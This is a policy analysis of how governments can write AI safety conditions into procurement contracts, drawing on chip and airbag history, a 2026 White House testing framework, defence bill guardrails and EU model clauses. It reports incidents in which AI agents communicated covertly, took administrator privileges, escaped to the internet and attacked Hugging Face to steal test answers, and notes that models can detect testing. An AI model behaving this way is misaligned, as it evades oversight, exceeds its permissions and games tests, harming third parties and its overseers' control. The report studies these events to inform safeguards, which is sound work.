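To make safety a condition of sale, an agency has to specify the safeguards it wants, test for them before choosing a supplier, find out about later failures, inspect the system, and be able to stop using it.

An agency needs to specify more than "safe" AI if testers are to have something to measure. It could, for example, accept only agents that cheat in at most 1 percent of runs on a private test like Gray Swan's. Of the six models compared earlier, only GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify. Two Claude models would also qualify at a limit of 5 percent, so the choice of limit affects how many companies can compete. Suppliers also learn from the requirement what to work on, and they may neglect faults that the test doesn't cover.

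Testing before the award can miss rare faults. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, it has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent runs without failing. To be 95 percent confident that failures are rarer than *p*, an agency therefore needs about

**n = 3 / p**

runs with no failures at all. Showing that an agent deletes the wrong file less than once in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 clean runs. They also have to resemble the agency's real work.

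The government's own testers are in a weak position to do this. CAISI has agreements to test the big developers' models, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. Congress has also weakened the government's position as a buyer, according to Gledhill. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, she warned that the previous year's defence bill would roll back testing requirements and reduce the cost data that contractors must disclose.

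Incident reporting depends on the supplier noticing the incident. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other in May 2026 while taking separate hacking tests. OpenAI did not discover that agents had gained administrator privileges until they caused an outage on 4 July. It removed the agents' message board, but within days they built another, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that the attacker was its own system, according to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

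A duty to report incidents needs a duty to monitor alongside it, with logs that the buyer can check. If a contract had required OpenAI to report incidents within three days of discovery, the government would still have heard nothing in May or June, because OpenAI had not yet noticed its models' escapes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff also missed their models' escapes at first. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they do notice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

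Checking logs takes people who understand them. *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the staff who oversee Pentagon contracts, just as its AI strategy gives officials more power to waive rules. A right to audit is then worth little. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on purchasing, says that many of AI's risks appear only after a contract begins, so both purchasing staff and the eventual users need to know how the technology works. It also recommends that agencies:

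- settle their policies on data, transparency and accountability before any particular purchase;
- involve technology, purchasing and programme staff from the start;
- put their own data in order;
- use open competition to avoid dependence on one supplier.

This advice is sensible, but it is mostly about becoming a competent buyer. An agency could follow all of it without asking for any safety tests.

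Finally, an agency that can't do without a product can't credibly threaten to stop using it. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. If Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The same dependence would have made the Pentagon reluctant to switch Claude off over a safety fault. A second supplier that can take over at short notice makes the threat to suspend use more believable.

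### Integrated circuits

The early market for integrated circuits, or chips, shows what a dominant buyer can achieve. Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the first chips around 1960. They were expensive and unproven, so commercial computer makers mostly kept using separate transistors. The Air Force wanted small, light electronics for its Minuteman II missile, whose guidance computer used about 2,000 chips. NASA needed chips for the computer that guided Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. The economist John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column is his market total multiplied by the share for defence and space.

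| Year | American production | Average price | Share for defence and space | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

The MIT laboratory that designed NASA's Apollo computer built the machine's logic from a single type of circuit so that it could test that type in huge numbers. Its engineers exposed the circuits to heat and other stresses, traced the causes of failures, and rejected whole batches when too many circuits failed. A manufacturer that wanted the biggest orders in the industry had to find out why its circuits failed and fix its production line.

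Government purchases of integrated circuits for missiles and the Apollo program paid for manufacturers' early practice, and the price fell by 95 percent in six years. Private buyers then got cheaper and more reliable circuits without having paid for the learning. In 1968 the military published standard methods for testing circuits, MIL-STD-883, which the industry still uses. Commercial demand would probably have arrived eventually without the missiles, so the government can't take credit for the whole fall in price, but its purchases do seem to have brought the market forward by some years. The example also suggests that strict checks and speed don't always conflict, because Apollo's engineers rejected bad batches even while racing the Soviet Union.

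### Airbags in government cars

In the mid-1980s the GSA ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags, equal to roughly one in 2,200 of the 11 million or so new cars Americans bought in 1985. Private demand had been discouraging, with General Motors selling only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s before it gave up on them. The GSA's order gave Ford a guaranteed sale and a reason to build airbags into an ordinary, inexpensive car. Ford soon offered them to other customers.

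The order did much less to put airbags in every car. In 1984 the Transportation Department had already told manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, either an airbag or a seat belt that fastened itself. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997, about 12 years after the GSA's order. The purchase probably made it harder for manufacturers to argue that airbags were impractical, but the law also put them in the cars of drivers who would never have paid extra for them.

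Airbags also show how a precise specification can go wrong. Federal crash tests in those years used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers made airbags that inflated with great force. By 2008 airbags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children. Airbags saved far more people than they killed, and regulators later changed the tests.

### Why AI is harder to buy safely

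The US government bought every integrated circuit in 1962, but governments probably supplied less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2026. They therefore can't repeat the approach that worked for Apollo, at least with frontier models, but they can still use the GSA's. Ford could fit airbags to 5,000 cars without changing the rest. An AI company can similarly add safeguards for one customer, and even a small customer can pay for separate servers, complete logs or an agent that needs approval before it deletes anything.

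Other safeguards change the model itself. If an agency wants a model that cheats less, the developer may have to retrain it, and will weigh the cost against its whole business instead of one contract. But if it does retrain the model, every other customer benefits too.

Apollo's engineers could also rely on a circuit built to an approved design to stay the same. But a developer may replace an AI model several times during a contract, and the 30,000 clean runs apply only to the version tested. The contract can require notice and a new test for each update, or let the agency keep the old version for a while. Both options conflict with Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days.

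Heating a circuit can reveal in days a weakness that would otherwise take years to appear. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI, which fails more from unfamiliar situations and clever attackers than from wear. AI models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which a circuit cannot do.

### The August meeting

After the escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic, federal officials had an unusually good chance to ask for stronger safeguards. On 4 August 2026, they briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on the framework that Trump had ordered in June. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main terms, based on reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but officials hadn't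 clearly defined either condition. They asked developers to submit models as close to launch as possible.

During the voluntary review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a secure environment, log everyone who used it and limit access by the company's staff. That would address the danger from models that companies use internally before release, as OpenAI was doing when its agents escaped. But it would burden the company more than a simple delay in release, because researchers couldn't freely use the model during the review.

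The framework at first left out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The Center for AI Safety notes that the White House soon planned to add them once they reached the frontier. Officials published none of this, and the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*. A Semafor columnist pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to test cars or approve medicines, and suspected that officials had little to hide yet because the science of testing these models was so young.

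Contracts were also at stake. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported that companies were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts flowing. The details of those pitches are mostly confidential, so it isn't clear what the government got for its money. More is known about what companies did in public:

- Anthropic had agreed by the end of June to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols, and strengthen Fable 5's filters against hacking.
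- OpenAI brought in METR, the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI safety group Redwood Research to check its account of the escape.
- OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of internal agents, slowed some research, and paused internal uses of its Astra model that didn't meet stricter security standards.

Anthropic's promises are the clearest case of government pressure, but officials got them by using export controls to delay the return of Fable 5. Officials can use that power on a company whether or not the government is its customer. OpenAI had just had a very public failure and had its own reasons to act.

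The Pentagon was sending suppliers mixed signals. It had told staff to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. But in June its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that companies had a responsibility to be careful about their models' potential as weapons, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants safeguards against everyone except the Pentagon. In that case, the department could make those safeguards a condition of its own contracts, but its AI strategy doesn't do so.

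### Guardrails in the defence bill

Congress can write safety conditions into the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the armed forces. In May and June 2026, five senators introduced bills on military AI, which Just Security, a national security law site, called one of the first serious efforts of its kind in Congress. *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER* (2026), from Sen. Slotkin's office, describes one such proposal, which would ban three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons.

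On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft that drew on several of these bills, with the agreement of its Republican majority. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out what it would require for autonomous weapons and military AI:

- people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control;
- the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets;
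- testers must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts;
- the Pentagon must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- AI may never make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These rules would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could no longer waive those parts. They would also cover more than weapons. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used AI heavily to plan strikes in its war with Iran, and that the proposal would require some governance of those planning systems too.

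The draft supports buying AI and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its protections against domestic surveillance are weaker than those in some of the senators' own bills. It also gives an important role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two thirds. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the commander of a proposed robotics command would become the main authority for testing autonomous systems in operation. That command would also train troops to use the systems, so it would have reasons to want good test results.

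None of this was law by mid-November. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran. The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the House draft for speeding up deployment without strengthening human control of autonomous weapons. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's version. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the bill without new measures that he thought would hurt the AI chip industry. The two chambers must still agree on a final text, and they could still drop the Senate's rules.

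### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can copy their safety terms from a template. In March 2025, a group of purchasing experts supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI contracts, building on terms written by the city of Amsterdam. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter version for other systems. A supplier that signs the full version must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and let the buyer audit the system.

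The clauses are voluntary, but the delay to the AI Act has made them more useful. The law's rules for AI in public benefits don't start until December 2027. A city that buys a benefits system now can put similar duties in the contract, so that they take effect a year earlier. The city still has to specify the details, such as how accurate the system must be and who will oversee it. A city without technical staff may leave these details vague, and then it will have little to enforce.

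### What contracts can't do

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, targeting and intelligence. She objects partly to its secrecy. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days and never said what kind of contract it was, and Altman announced the later surveillance terms in a social media post. Voters had no say in the terms, even though the terms affected their rights.

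Governments can make contracts less secret. The GSA took public comments on its AI clause, and anyone can read the European clauses. An army has good reasons to hide which targets an AI system is helping to find, but much weaker reasons to hide how many errors it will tolerate, unless an enemy could exploit that number.

Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them. Claude reached classified networks partly through software from Palantir, a defence contractor, so the agreement between Palantir and Anthropic could matter as much as anything the Pentagon signed. An agency can require its main contractor to pass safety conditions on to its own suppliers. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer and that its requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere. But these requirements don't affect a developer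 that has no interest in government work, and a foreign company that gives away its models may have none.

A law could reach such companies, at least those operating in the country. After the escapes, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require certain developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that OpenAI's models had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If an agency had suspended its contract during those days, it would have stopped using OpenAI's products, but that would not have stopped the escaped models.

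Tillipman also argues that legal remedies come too late. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that objects to how the government uses its product usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, perhaps years later. This is a strong objection to relying on a supplier's limits, but it is much weaker when the government demands the safeguards, because the government can order changes or end the contract whenever it likes. However, nobody can make it do so. If officials stop caring about a safety term, people harmed by the system generally can't enforce it, because they didn't sign the contract. Controls built into the product, such as OpenAI's classifiers, are more dependable than contract terms because they can prevent a forbidden action.

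A new administration can rewrite contract terms more easily than it can repeal a law. Some effects outlast the contract, as those of the military's circuit tests did, because suppliers have already learned to meet the standard and other customers expect it. Terms that cost a supplier money every month, such as a requirement to employ staff to monitor agents, are much more likely to disappear, so they most need the backing of a statute like the Senate's draft.

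The last objection is that strict conditions drive suppliers away, which would slow the adoption that proponents of the race argument want. Whether suppliers leave depends on the size of the contract. Suppose a safety audit costs $500,000 and a supplier's profit before that cost is 20 percent of the contract's value. On a $10 million contract, the supplier still earns $1.5 million. On a $1 million contract, it loses $300,000, so a small firm would turn it down and the work would go to larger competitors.

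The government can avoid much of this by paying for the audit itself, or by letting all agencies that buy the same model for similar work rely on one audit. Large developers are less likely to leave over a modest cost. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would do whatever the government asked. He meant that it would accept fewer limits, but a company that eager for the business might also accept more testing.
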